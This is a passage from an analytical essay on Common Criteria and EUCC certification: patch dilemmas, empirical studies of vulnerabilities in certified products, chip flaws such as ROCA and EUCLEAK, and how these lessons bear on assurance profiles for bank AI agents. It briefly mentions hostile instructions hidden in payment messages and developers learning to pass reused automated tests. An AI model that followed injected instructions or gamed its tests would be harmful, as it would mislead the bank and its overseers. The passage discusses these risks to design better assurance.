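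Most operators should probably patch, since a flaw attackers know about is usually riskier than a small change no laboratory has examined. The choice is harder for an agency whose purchasing rules require a certified version.

Settings also change over time. An administrator may enable an old encryption method for one legacy client, or turn on a troubleshooting option and forget about it. The device is then no longer in its evaluated configuration, and nobody is warned. Patel points out that nobody is responsible for monitoring this, because certification is meant for use at the time of purchase.

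Patel's main remedy is a command that makes a device report whether it is still in the evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules have had similar indicators for years, and some vendors already supply tools that check. Such a command would show when a device has left the evaluated configuration, but it would not update the certificate. Patel regards E9 as a flaw in the evaluation model itself.

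### Minor and major changes

Assurance continuity is the procedure for extending a certificate without a full new evaluation. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body, offers two routes for a changed product, maintenance and re-evaluation. It follows requirements that the recognition arrangement, the CCRA, last updated in February 2024. An earlier edition of those requirements, CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), sets out the steps:

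1. The vendor changes the product, tests it, and updates the evidence that the change affects.
2. The vendor writes an impact analysis, which explains what the change does to the assurance, and sends it to the scheme that issued the certificate.
3. The scheme decides whether the change is minor or major. It may also consider other factors, such as how long ago it certified the product.
4. For a minor change, the scheme adds the new version to the product's listing and publishes a maintenance report. For a major change, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results where it can, and the scheme issues a new certificate.

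A laboratory takes part in maintenance only if the vendor's development environment has changed. Otherwise the scheme relies on the vendor's analysis, and CCDB assumes an appropriate level of trust in the vendor. This saves a lot of work when a vendor corrects a manual or adds a hardware model. But the vendor wants the change to count as minor, and outsiders see only the maintenance report, not the full analysis.

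Maintenance also gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate. A version that a scheme added to its list last week could rely on a vulnerability search from three years ago. To get that assurance, a vendor needs a third procedure, re-assessment, in which a laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on an unchanged product. The sponsor decides whether to publish the result.

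### What 25 maintenance updates contained

Janovsky and colleagues looked for certified products that had at least one known vulnerability between certification and a later maintenance update. They found 25 such updates, all of which included some vulnerability analysis, and read them by hand. Three things troubled them:

- One update changed the manual to make sure that a vulnerable feature, off by default, stayed off. The feature apparently remained in the product.
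- One product received an update three years after certification that fixed three vulnerabilities. All three had been public before the product was certified.
- Several updates argued that a vulnerability lay outside the Target of Evaluation (TOE), but gave the reasons only in the unpublished impact analysis.

The three-year delay is the most serious finding, although it concerns a single product. The original evaluation should have included a search for publicly known flaws, so the evaluators either missed these three or decided they did not matter. The vendor may also have sent customers a fix much earlier and only later asked the scheme to cover it. In that case, customers could have been safe for years, but only by running an uncertified version.

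The other two patterns are harder to judge. Disabling a vulnerable feature can be a reasonable temporary fix, and a flaw can be outside the TOE. An outsider needs the impact analysis to tell whether either argument is sound in a given case. The review also can't establish how common any of these patterns are, because it covered only updates that followed a known vulnerability.

### Europe's rules for patches

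The EU's scheme, the EUCC, tries to resolve part of the dilemma. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) lets a vendor have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. The laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as described and that changes to separate parts of the product do not affect the TOE's security. The steps the vendor may take later depend on the patch.

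| Patch | What the vendor does | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the TOE | Applies it and reports it within five working days | None |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Applies it and sends it to the laboratory within five working days | The certification body updates it as needed |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Sends it for re-evaluation within five working days, and may deploy it in the meantime | Re-evaluation follows |
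| Makes a major change to fix a newly found flaw without critical effects | Asks for an ordinary review | The new version waits for the outcome |

The third row is an improvement because the rules allow a vendor to release an urgent fix before the laboratory has finished. The dilemma remains for flaws in the fourth row, which attackers may be able to exploit even though the effects are not critical.

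The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) makes that row more important. It defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate, and its examples include changes that resolve an exploitable vulnerability. The Commission reasons that the effects of a bug fix are hard to predict, and that several minor changes can add up to a major one. Both points are fair, but the fixes that customers need most will take the slower route, even though they are supposed to make the product safer.

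The EUCC also requires the certificate holder, after certification, to record every potential vulnerability it learns of and analyze the impact. If the product probably no longer conforms to its certificate, the holder must report this without undue delay. An exploitable flaw leads to a review of the certificate if the holder can fix it, and to withdrawal if not. If the product is a component of other certified products, the holder must also warn the holders of those certificates.

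A vendor that neglects these duties has at most 30 days to propose a remedy before the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, or up to a year with extensions. The vendor must tell its customers about it. National authorities must also sample at least 4% of certificates each year.

These duties make somebody responsible for watching the product, but they do much less about drift in customers' settings, which the vendor usually can't see. The EUCC has issued certificates only since April 2025, so it is too early to tell how well vendors comply.

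### How far behind is the certified version?

Suppose a vendor releases a new version every R days, and the evaluation of a version finishes E days after its release. When the certificate is issued, the certified version is about E/R releases behind the latest one. If E is 180 and R is 60, it is three releases behind.

That assumes the vendor submits every release, which keeps three evaluations running at once. If the vendor waits for one certificate before submitting the next version, the certified version is three releases behind when its certificate is issued and five behind just before a new certificate replaces it.

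If E is shorter than R, the current version is certified for a fraction 1 − E/R of the time. With E = 14 and R = 60, that is 77%. The table gives other values. The release intervals are assumed because model suppliers do not keep to one schedule. The 28-day and 56-day rows match the usual range for AIUC-1 certification.

| Evaluation time (E) | New version every 60 days | New version every 30 days |
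|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Never current, 3 releases behind | Never current, 6 releases behind |
| 56 days | Current 7% of the time | Never current, about 2 releases behind |
| 28 days | Current 53% of the time | Current 7% of the time |
| 14 days | Current 77% of the time | Current 53% of the time |
| 1 day | Current 98% of the time | Current 97% of the time |

Faster evaluation helps only once the evaluation time, E, is shorter than the time between releases, R. With a release every 60 days, cutting the evaluation from 180 days to 90 would still leave no day on which the current version had a certificate.

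An agent's tools and controls can also change, as well as its model. If each of the three changes every 60 days, at evenly spaced times, the deployment changes every 20 days. If each evaluation takes 14 days, the deployment would be certified for only 6 of every 20 days, or 30% of the time.

### When an agent's profile expires

Under the Agent Reliability Profile (ARP), a claim lapses when its time limit runs out or when something on its invalidation list happens. The time limit is a month at most in both of the draft's examples. The list covers changes the bank knows about, such as new delegation paths between agents or a model update that can alter tested behavior, and the time limit is a backstop for other changes. Hsu and colleagues also suggest a stricter version, in which a profile lapses unless the bank supports it with new information every so many days.

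In one scenario, a bank uses an agent to sort out problem payments. The vendor releases a new model version, a change that is on the invalidation list. The bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day.

The committee then faces the patch dilemma. If the new model is better at ignoring hostile instructions hidden in a payment message, the bank has good reason to install it right away. But the existing test results apply only to the old model. The bank can run the agent without a valid profile, stop using it, or stay on the old version for as long as the vendor offers it, whereas a firewall's owner can keep running old software indefinitely.

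Someone must also decide whether a change "can alter tested behavior". As with the impact analysis, the party that wants to avoid a retest will judge this first. A firewall vendor can compare two versions of the source code and argue that a change touches only one function. But new model weights may affect everything the agent does, and nobody can reliably tell how its behavior has changed by inspecting the weights. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting.

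### What if the supplier changes the model quietly?

A company that hosts a model can alter it without renaming it, for instance by adding a filter or compressing it to save money. The bank's profile would still name the same version, but the claim might no longer be true. Nobody at the bank would know about the change, so nothing would trigger the invalidation list.

The one-month limit helps only if the agent is tested at each renewal. Then a change at a random point in the month would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average. At Level 1 nobody runs the agent, so the bank could renew a false profile every month without noticing.

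Daily checks would work better. Suppose an agent normally fails 2% of a fixed set of test scenarios, and an unannounced change raises this to 6%. If the bank runs 100 scenarios a day and raises an alarm at six or more failures, it has about a 56% chance of noticing the change on the first day and 91% within three days. When nothing has changed, it would get a false alarm roughly every two months. But the checks can detect only changes that affect results on those scenarios, so a model that became worse at spotting one unusual laundering pattern could pass every day if no scenario tests for it.

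A bank's contract with its supplier can reduce the problem by requiring fixed versions and advance notice of changes, but a business partner who reads the profile has to trust that the bank has such a contract and that the supplier honors it. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers controls when the model changes.

### One platform, thousands of profiles

Many banks build their agents on a shared internal platform. Hsu and colleagues propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do. Software must enforce a maximum autonomy tier, make certain classes of action unavailable, and keep each session away from data it isn't authorized to read. Each agent's own profile can then cite these limits.

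A single session that gets past the ceiling disproves the platform's claim and voids the platform profile, along with every profile that rests on it. A material change to the underlying platform also voids them all. Reviewing and signing new profiles for 20,000 agents at 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, even if software did all the drafting.

That severity is appropriate for a breach, because every agent on the platform may share the weakness. For routine updates it is burdensome, and it gives the platform team a reason to call an update immaterial. Hsu and colleagues therefore require the platform to record which components each profile depends on, so that an update to one tool voids only the profiles of agents that use it.

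Such maps can miss dependencies. In 2017, a flaw emerged in an Infineon cryptographic library. Janovsky and colleagues report that following references between certificates leads to more than a hundred products, but not to Estonia's identity card, which used the same library on a different chip. A map for agents would need to include shared libraries, models and credential templates as well as the platform's own tools.

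### Which kind of certificate can keep up?

An assessor could certify the supplier's process by evaluating how it builds and tests its releases, then examining a sample of them. The EUCC's patch procedure is a limited version of this. A process certificate remains valid across releases, but even a good process sometimes produces a bad version. The bank's assessor would also need access to the model supplier, and the supplier may refuse.

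**The certificate could cover only a stable core**, a small part of the product that rarely changes. The platform profile does this for agents, because its limits should hold whichever model runs inside them. But those limits would not stop a new model from recommending that analysts close suspicious alerts, since the agent would still be within its permissions. Patel discusses both of these options for ordinary software and finds that neither is yet in a form that schemes could use.

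Software could automatically re-test the agent after every change and renew the claim if the agent passes. Shajari proposes a more gradual version, in which the system tracks which evidence supports each permission. When a change undermines some of the evidence, the agent loses the permissions that depended on it and can regain them after new tests. A trading agent, for example, might lose permission to place orders but still be allowed to recommend them. The system would also reject any order the agent had already queued, before it reached the market.

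This would ease the patch dilemma, since a bank could install an update immediately and give the agent less to do until the tests finished. However, someone has to declare in advance what each piece of evidence depends on, and Shajari has tried the design only on simulated trading. Automatic tests also check only what their authors thought of. If the bank writes them and reuses them for years, its developers will learn how to pass them.

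Model updates will probably favor automatic re-testing of the agent's behavior, combined with a slower human assessment of the platform's limits. Automatic re-testing is the only one of the three that can check each new model's behavior within a day or so. There is perhaps a 75% chance that by the end of 2029, banks that use ARPs or similar profiles will renew most of their Level 2 profiles this way after a model update. The chance that a financial supervisor will let a Level 3 profile stay valid after a model update on automated tests alone is lower, at about 35%. Assessors will more often sign for the platform and the quality of the tests, so banks will still have to wait for assessors.

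The forecast would be wrong if suppliers offered banks model versions that stayed fixed for a year or more. With R = 365, the current version would be certified 85% of the time even if each assessment took 56 days, so there would be little need for anything new. The forecast could also be wrong if an update passed every automated test and then caused a large loss, because supervisors might then require a person to approve each new version.

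## Were certified products safer?

In 2006, GAO reported that NIAP had never measured whether its evaluations worked. Laboratories knew which flaws they had found and which vendors had fixed, but NIAP officials said nondisclosure agreements made this information hard to collect. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, such as the number of flaws found and fixed.

Much of the later evidence comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who compared certificates with public vulnerability records. They mostly compared certified products with one another, which leaves open whether a certified product is safer than a similar uncertified one, the question a buyer would most want answered.

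### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the international Common Criteria portal. They then looked for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue run by NIST. The catalogue lists the products that each vulnerability affects and scores its severity from 0 to 10. Unfortunately, its product names often differ from those on the certificates, so the researchers wrote software to match them:

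1. The software extracts the vendor, product name and version from the certificate's record.
2. It keeps only catalogue entries with the same vendor and the same major and minor version. A certificate for version 5.1.2 can match an entry for version 5.1.
3. It compares the spelling of the names and accepts entries above a similarity threshold.
4. It assigns to the certified product every vulnerability listed for the accepted entries.

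Two of the researchers checked the matches by hand for 100 randomly chosen certificates that had at least one, and 89% of the matches were correct. This precision figure doesn't account for matches the software missed, and there were probably many. The software found a catalogue entry for only 684 certificates, or 13% of the total.

At least one known vulnerability affected 88 active and 274 archived certificates, about 7% of the total. Most of the other 93% had no catalogue entry to check, so they can't be assumed free of known flaws. Among the 684 certificates that did have an entry, about half had a vulnerability. That share is probably too high for certified products in general, because a product is more likely to have an entry if somebody has reported a flaw in it. The real figure is probably between 7% and 50%.

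The matches also include some flaws that evaluators could not fairly have been expected to catch. Janovsky and colleagues treat the whole product as the Target of Evaluation, although many certificates cover only some parts. They argue that this is what users expect. The assumption is reasonable for judging whether the product is safe, but less so for judging whether the laboratory did its job. Also, 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before certification. Vendors may have already patched some of these, but certificates do not record which patches the evaluated version contained.

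Smart cards are the largest gap in the vulnerability data. They account for about a third of all certificates, but Janovsky and colleagues could match only two distinct vulnerabilities to them, affecting 23 certificates. They left smart cards out of the rest of their analysis because the industry does not report flaws mainly through the public catalogue.

The study's one comparison with uncertified software covered the kinds of flaws, not how often they occur. Certified products seem to have much the same kinds of flaws as other software. Buffer overflows, a common programming error in handling memory, were the most frequent kind in certified products. The eight most common kinds in an earlier study of open-source projects were all among the fifteen most common in certified products.

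### Did deeper evaluation go with fewer flaws?

To answer this, Janovsky and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It measures how closely two rankings of the same products agree. If no two products tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of products and d is the difference between a product's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

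Suppose five products, one at each level from EAL1 to EAL5, have vulnerabilities with average severities of 9.8, 7.5, 8.1, 6.1 and 5.3. Severity falls as the level rises, except from EAL2 to EAL3. The squared rank differences add up to 38, so ρ is −0.9.

The real correlations were much weaker. They cover only vulnerabilities that became public while the product's certificate was valid. The first row below is for the overall assurance level, and the others are for individual assurance requirements, each with its own levels.

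| What the researchers ranked | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
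| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Handling of reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Configuration management is how a vendor keeps track of the versions and parts of its product.

The correlations with the number of vulnerabilities are too small to matter to a buyer. Several are statistically significant, but with more than 2,000 certificates in the sample, even a trivial correlation can be. Missing matches between certificates and catalogue entries may also have hidden a stronger relationship. The EAL correlation uses 2,927 certificates, but the software found catalogue entries for only 684 in the whole dataset, so at least 2,243 were counted as having no vulnerabilities because it found no entry for them.

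Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong, but "modest" would be more accurate. If both rankings came from data that followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.28 would mean that, of two products picked at random, the one with the higher level had the less severe vulnerabilities about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Average severity can also be calculated only for products with at least one vulnerability, and the reported significance implies that there were only about 200 of these.

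Even a solid correlation would have several possible explanations. Deeper evaluation may remove the worst flaws, or careful vendors may be more willing to pay for a high level. The mix of products could also produce the result. Suppose most printers were certified at EAL2 and most operating systems at EAL4, and printer flaws had higher severity scores because they were easier to exploit over a network. Severity would then fall as the level rose, even if deeper evaluation made no difference. The researchers report that the share of products with known vulnerabilities was similar across categories other than smart cards, but severity could still differ between them.

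The last row of the table covers the vendor's procedures for receiving flaw reports and fixing the flaws. Products that met more demanding versions of this requirement had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities, probably because vendors with good procedures publish more of their flaws. This makes these vendors look worse in a count of public vulnerabilities than vendors that conceal flaws.

Leaving out smart cards also removed most of the deeply evaluated products. According to *Chain of trust*, smart cards make up 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about the levels with the most thorough evaluation. Most of the evidence about those levels comes from a few well-known failures.

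### Four flaws in certified chips

*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) disclosed a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library that had gone unnoticed since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+. The researchers found it without reverse-engineering the chip. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number could be a hundred or even a thousand times higher.

The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) counts a billion or more vulnerable chips worldwide, including those in 800,000 Estonian ID cards. Neither the vendors nor the international notification system warned Estonia adequately. It was able to act because the researchers had informed it.

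The Minerva flaw affected the Athena IDProtect smart card, which was certified at EAL4+ according to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2021). *Minerva*, a page by the CRoCS research group at Masaryk University, which helped find the flaw, traces it to a software toolbox from the chip maker Atmel. The toolbox received its own certificate in 2009, and the public vulnerability record dates from 2019, so the flaw probably went unnoticed for about ten years. Janovsky and colleagues found 32 other certificates that refer directly to products with the suspect software and might be affected.

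Two certified parts can evidently make an insecure product if someone combines them badly. The toolbox's certificate may have been accurate. Its Security Target described a protected version of certain functions and a faster, unprotected version, and the card's developers probably used the faster one by mistake.

TPM-Fail affected trusted platform modules (TPMs), chips that protect a computer's cryptographic keys. The French scheme certified the STMicroelectronics chip in 2018, and *SoK* counts the case among flaws in products with high assurance levels. The vulnerability record is from 2019, so the flaw came to light within about a year of certification, although it may have existed longer. The discoverers named one affected certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues later found six with matching software versions.

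EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, lasted the longest of the four. Roche (2024) estimates that it existed for more than 14 years and went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. On the Common Criteria's 1-to-5 scale for vulnerability analysis, evaluators had assessed the TPMs at grade 4 and the other chips at grade 5, the most demanding. Roche's slides on the paper reproduce Infineon's description of one affected chip family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+.

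As far as Roche knows, every Infineon security chip that runs the library is vulnerable. So are all YubiKey 5 login keys with software older than version 5.7. An attacker needs physical access to the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill, so the practical danger is much smaller than the range of affected products suggests. NinjaLab, Roche's company, advises that logging in with an affected key is still safer than using no key. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's certification body later issued three new certificates for TPMs with corrected software and was still analyzing other products at the time.

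The 80 evaluations that missed the same flaw were not independent. If they had been, and each had a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been less than 2%. *Chain of trust* explains that a vendor who builds on a certified component usually has to prove only that the new product uses it correctly, and evaluators can reuse results across a family of similar chips. This reuse saves a lot of money, but it means that 80 certificates can rest on far fewer than 80 separate searches for flaws. Laboratories may also have shared the same wrong idea of where to look.

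When certified products share a component, a single mistake in it can affect many of them. In November 2023, 23% of all valid smart-card certificates depended on the ten components that other products relied on most. One of the chips with the ROCA flaw had 77 other certified products depending on it, directly or indirectly.

These cases are famous because the chips were certified and widely used, so they are a poor guide to how often deep evaluation fails. They do show that it can miss a serious flaw for a decade or more. Several researchers on the sec-certs study also helped discover ROCA or Minerva, so they have unusual expertise and perhaps a tendency to focus on failures.

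### The case that evaluation helped

Evaluators find flaws, and vendors fix many of them. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every evaluated product had software flaws. They reported two or three fixes per evaluation, which would come to roughly 250 to 380 fixes across the 127 products on NIAP's list in early 2006. At least some of these fixes probably made customers safer.

It is hard to say how much safer certified products were, because nobody published how serious the flaws found during evaluation were or whether vendors would have found them anyway. According to GAO, a vendor could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. The certification then would not cover that feature, but customers may still have had the flaw in their product.

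The 362 products with known vulnerabilities had more than eight each on average. Removing two or three flaws during an evaluation is useful, but it could easily leave most of them in place. The comparison is rough because the average counts flaws from before certification and flaws in parts of the product that certification didn't cover, and it leaves out products with no known vulnerabilities.

Evaluation may also have improved how vendors work. Officials at six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said it improved their development process, and laboratories said that vendors adopted test methods and documentation from evaluations for their own quality assurance. The vendors had chosen this expensive process, so they had little reason to tell government auditors that it was useless. But their account fits the correlations fairly well, because configuration management, which concerns the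 vendor's habits, had the strongest correlation with lower severity.

Better development would help even customers who never run the certified version. It would also make the benefit harder to detect, because a vendor could apply what it learned from one evaluation to its uncertified products too.

Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 also reported benefits. Eleven said having evaluated products available helped them decide what to buy, and nine mentioned thorough and accurate documentation. These benefits are real, but an agency could have them without having fewer break-ins.

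Smart cards are the best argument for deep evaluation, despite ROCA and EUCLEAK. Their makers deliberately keep them simple, and skilled laboratories attack them with methods that ordinary products never face. Even successful attacks tend to be difficult. Researchers broke an NXP security chip used in Google's Titan login key, but they wrote that attacking such a chip directly is usually very hard, and they worked first on a related card that gave them more control. ROCA is an important exception because an attacker needed no physical access.

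Some schemes also require recent evidence. In Germany and the Netherlands, when a certified product is built on other certified parts, the oldest certificate involved is supposed to be re-evaluated every 18 months. *Chain of trust* found that 1% of Dutch certificates for such products broke this rule, compared with 23% of German ones, though unpublished re-assessments could explain part of the difference.

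It is unclear how much evaluation contributed to the good security record of smart cards. A simple product is easier to secure, and banks had a strong interest in preventing card fraud. The record of smart cards may therefore be a poor guide to what the same evaluation would do for an operating system.

### A study that could settle the matter

A good study would compare pairs of products, one certified and one not, that do the same job, came out at about the same time and sold to similar customers. Ideally, each pair would come from the same vendor, since otherwise a difference in security might only reflect that one company is more careful.

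Finding such pairs would be difficult in a market where every large customer requires certification. Researchers could instead use a change in the rules, such as the American purchasing mandate of July 2002, which gave makers of products for national security systems a new reason to seek certificates. A study could compare the change in their products' security after that date with the change in similar products sold only to businesses. This would remove constant differences between the two groups, but not the effects of anything else that happened to only one of them in the same period.

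The study would also need to measure exposure. Suppose a million units of firewall A are in use for a year and suffer 500 break-ins, while 50,000 units of firewall B suffer 100. B's break-in rate is four times A's, even though A had five times as many break-ins. Popular products also attract more researchers, who find and publish more flaws, so it is better to count vulnerabilities that attackers have used than those that have only been reported. For American network devices, researchers could compare every version on NIAP's list, along with uncertified competitors, against the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

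Data on versions matters just as much, because many customers of a "certified product" run a different version or set it up differently from how the laboratory tested it. If the certified version, set up as tested, halved the rate of break-ins but only 20% of customers ran it that way, a study that counted all customers as protected would find a reduction of only 10% and might conclude that certification has little effect. A reliable study would also have to record whether each exploited flaw was in the part of the product that the laboratory examined.

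Researchers could struggle to find enough certified products. If 10% of uncertified products suffered an exploited flaw within three years and certification cut this to 5%, they would need about 435 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The US scheme certified 73 products in 2024, so at that rate it would take six years to issue enough certificates. Several countries would have to pool their data.

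A cheaper approach would be to give independent experts the same budget to attack each product, without telling them which products were certified. This would work even for smart cards, because it does not depend on vendors reporting flaws. But it would measure only resistance to those experts, and a few weeks of testing would probably have missed a flaw like EUCLEAK.

Janovsky and colleagues recommend that schemes give every certificate a unique number, link it to the product's entry in the vulnerability catalogue, describe the evaluated part in a form that software can read, and publish the reason when a certificate ends early. It is currently unclear why some do. The researchers found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of those products had a known vulnerability. Most of the recommended information already exists somewhere, so recording it would cost very little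 compared with the evaluation itself.

### What agent schemes should record from the start

An outcome study could be much easier for AI agents. A bank can log everything an agent does, whereas a firewall vendor often doesn't know how its customers have set up their devices. The ARP would also cover agents that no independent assessor has tested, because Hsu and colleagues want banks to list all their agents at Level 1. The untested agents could serve as the comparison group that the Common Criteria lacks.

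The draft already includes some of the records that a study would need:

| What to record | Why it matters | Is it in the ARP draft? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact deployment and the dates it was in force | Researchers can connect an incident to the right configuration | Yes |
| The number of tasks and actions of each class | Counts of incidents become rates | Not a minimum field, though logs could supply it |
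| Incidents and near misses, under one definition | This is the outcome that the study measures | Telemetry may feed back into the profile, but there is no common incident record |
| Flaws found in testing, and whether the bank fixed them or narrowed the claim | Researchers can tell what the assessment changed | Partly, since profiles list open findings |
| Agents that failed, withdrew or never sought verification | Leaving them out would make verified agents look better or worse than they are | Partly, through Level 1 and the "unprofiled" status |

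Banks would have to keep these records long after a profile expires. If a profile lasts a month and somebody discovers a mishandled case six months later, the relevant profile is several renewals old. From the beginning, contracts with assessors should also allow the release of summary figures, or nondisclosure agreements could block the evidence again, as they did for NIAP.

Comparing Level 3 agents with Level 1 agents would be misleading even with perfect records. Hsu and colleagues recommend Level 3 for higher-risk agents, so those agents could have more incidents even if verification made each of them safer. Comparing patients who received intensive care with those who did not is misleading for the same reason.

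Banks could solve this by randomizing the order of assessments. A bank with 100 similar agents and enough assessors for 25 each quarter could draw lots to decide which go first. During the first three quarters, it could compare verified agents with similar ones still waiting. Every agent would eventually be assessed, and the bank would need a queue anyway. The bank should limit what agents that could do serious harm may do until they are assessed.

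If unverified agents cause ten incidents per million tasks and verified agents cause five, a study would need about five million tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming incidents are independent. A large bank might reach that number within months. But incidents often will not be independent. If a model update causes the same mistake in 500 agents, it counts more like one failure than 500, so the study would need data from several models and platforms.

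Hsu and colleagues say a profile needs predictive value to become a standard, and the last of their twelve research questions is which measures in a profile best predict real incidents and how well agents recover from them. But none of the five phases in their program includes a study to answer that question. By their criterion, Level 2 testing succeeds if it produces findings that surprise the bank. Such findings are useful, but they resemble the evidence NIAP had in 2006, when officials knew that evaluators found flaws but not whether customers were safer. A registry, if there is one, would be the natural place to pool incident reports from different banks.

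There is perhaps a 20% chance that anyone will publish a comparison of incident rates between independently verified bank agents and similar unverified ones by the end of 2030. Banks will be reluctant to disclose incidents, and few will want to randomly choose which agents to assess unless a banking supervisor asks them to. Such a study would be much more likely if banks had to report agent incidents in a standard format, along with the number of tasks the agents performed.

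## Which differences between agents and ordinary products could make the forecast wrong?

The forecasts so far assume that an agent's profile will go wrong in much the same ways as a firewall's certificate. Some differences make agents harder to assure than firewalls, so the forecasts could be too optimistic. Others give assurance schemes for agents tools that the Common Criteria never had.

### Requirements that nobody can list

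Common Criteria profiles are precise because their claims are lists. A network device's Security Target names the cipher suites it supports, and the evaluator offers each one to see whether the device accepts it. In *SoK*, Patel argues that machine learning doesn't fit this method. A model's behavior is a learned function, and people discover its typical failures by using it, not by reading a specification. Patel finds it unclear what a functional requirement should specify even for a classifier, which only sorts inputs into categories.

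Parts of an Agent Reliability Profile (ARP) avoid this problem. An assessor can compare an agent's credentials with the twelve action classes one by one, or attempt a payment just above the cap. But no list can cover all the ways an agent might invent a fact or fail to recognize that a task is outside its domain. The Common Criteria record is therefore a better guide to how assessors will check permissions and controls than to how they will check an agent's judgment.

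Sorting actions into types doesn't solve this. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that proposes two troop movements. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who grouped both as "reassign a unit" might test only the first. Similarly, in a bank, a recommendation to close an alert belongs to class A4 whether the customer is a student or a money launderer.

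### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO military bodies. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and they argue that agents weaken all eight. The right-hand column below applies each assumption to the agent that sorts money-laundering alerts.

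| What testers assume | How the alert agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behavior falls into classes, and one test can represent each class | Two similar alerts lead the agent down very different paths |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which records to look up |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | The bank's platform gives the agent a new tool during a session |
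| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | One early mistake affects every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent keeps notes on past cases and begins to rely on them |
| The objective stays the same | With a backlog to clear, the agent begins to favor speed |
| Parts behave the same together as they did alone | A retrieval agent and a drafting agent each pass, but the second repeats the first one's error |
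| A person can supervise the system | Analysts approve recommendations within seconds |

This is an analysis of documents, supplemented by a dozen interviews. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and mostly inferred the weaknesses from what agents are like. They note that classified programs may already have better methods. Banks have an easier task than armies in some respects, since they can usually pause an agent without serious consequences, while an army might lose a battle by doing so.

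Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support a broad claim that an agent is reliable. As the methods mature, testers could support narrower claims about behavior within a bounded mission, limits that software enforces, and how much results vary between runs. An ARP's claim is roughly of this narrower kind. If Level 3 profiles mostly describe limited agents, as forecast, the reason may be that honest assessors can't yet verify anything broader.

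### Thin tests and bounded searches

Patel's class E6 covers true claims that evaluators test less thoroughly than the certificate implies. The certificate records the same pass however thorough the testing was. A network device is easy to test as a server because the evaluator's computer starts each connection. When the device acts as a client, it has to start the connection itself, and evaluators sometimes had to copy their test tools onto it. Evaluators also can't trigger some failures from outside, such as a fault in the device's source of randomness, so they test a specially modified build that differs slightly from the product customers buy. The prescribed tests mostly cover requirements one at a time and seldom in combination.

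Agents will have their own version of E6. Testing an agent on 500 routine alerts is much easier than testing what happens when a data source fails halfway through a case and the analyst on call is slow to respond. But Hsu and colleagues include tool failures and delayed handoffs among the scenarios to test, and they want a coverage record that shows what the tests missed. That record would give a reader more information than a Common Criteria certificate does.

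Class E7 concerns vulnerability analysis, and here agents look worse. As in the Cisco evaluation, a laboratory working from a profile looks mainly for flaws that are already public. The search depends on names, so if nobody tells the evaluator that a device contains an old encryption library, the search will miss that library's flaws. Beyond known flaws, the laboratory decides how hard to look. (Patel has less firsthand experience of this class than of the others.)

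This open-ended search makes up most of the hostile testing of an agent, whereas a firewall evaluation also includes a long list of prescribed tests. A sentence that tricks a model can't be added to such a list until somebody finds it. An assessor hired by the bank would therefore have discretion over a much larger share of the work than a Common Criteria laboratory does, and the forecast may understate how lenient assessors will be.

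### What does a clean test record prove?

Since nobody can list an agent's correct behavior, a domain template could set a maximum failure rate instead. The number of test runs then matters a great deal. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n runs produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

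| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% | About 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 33 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need roughly 4,700 runs to support a failure rate of 0.1%. Hsu and colleagues leave the number of runs to each test plan and recommend more where results vary or mistakes are serious.

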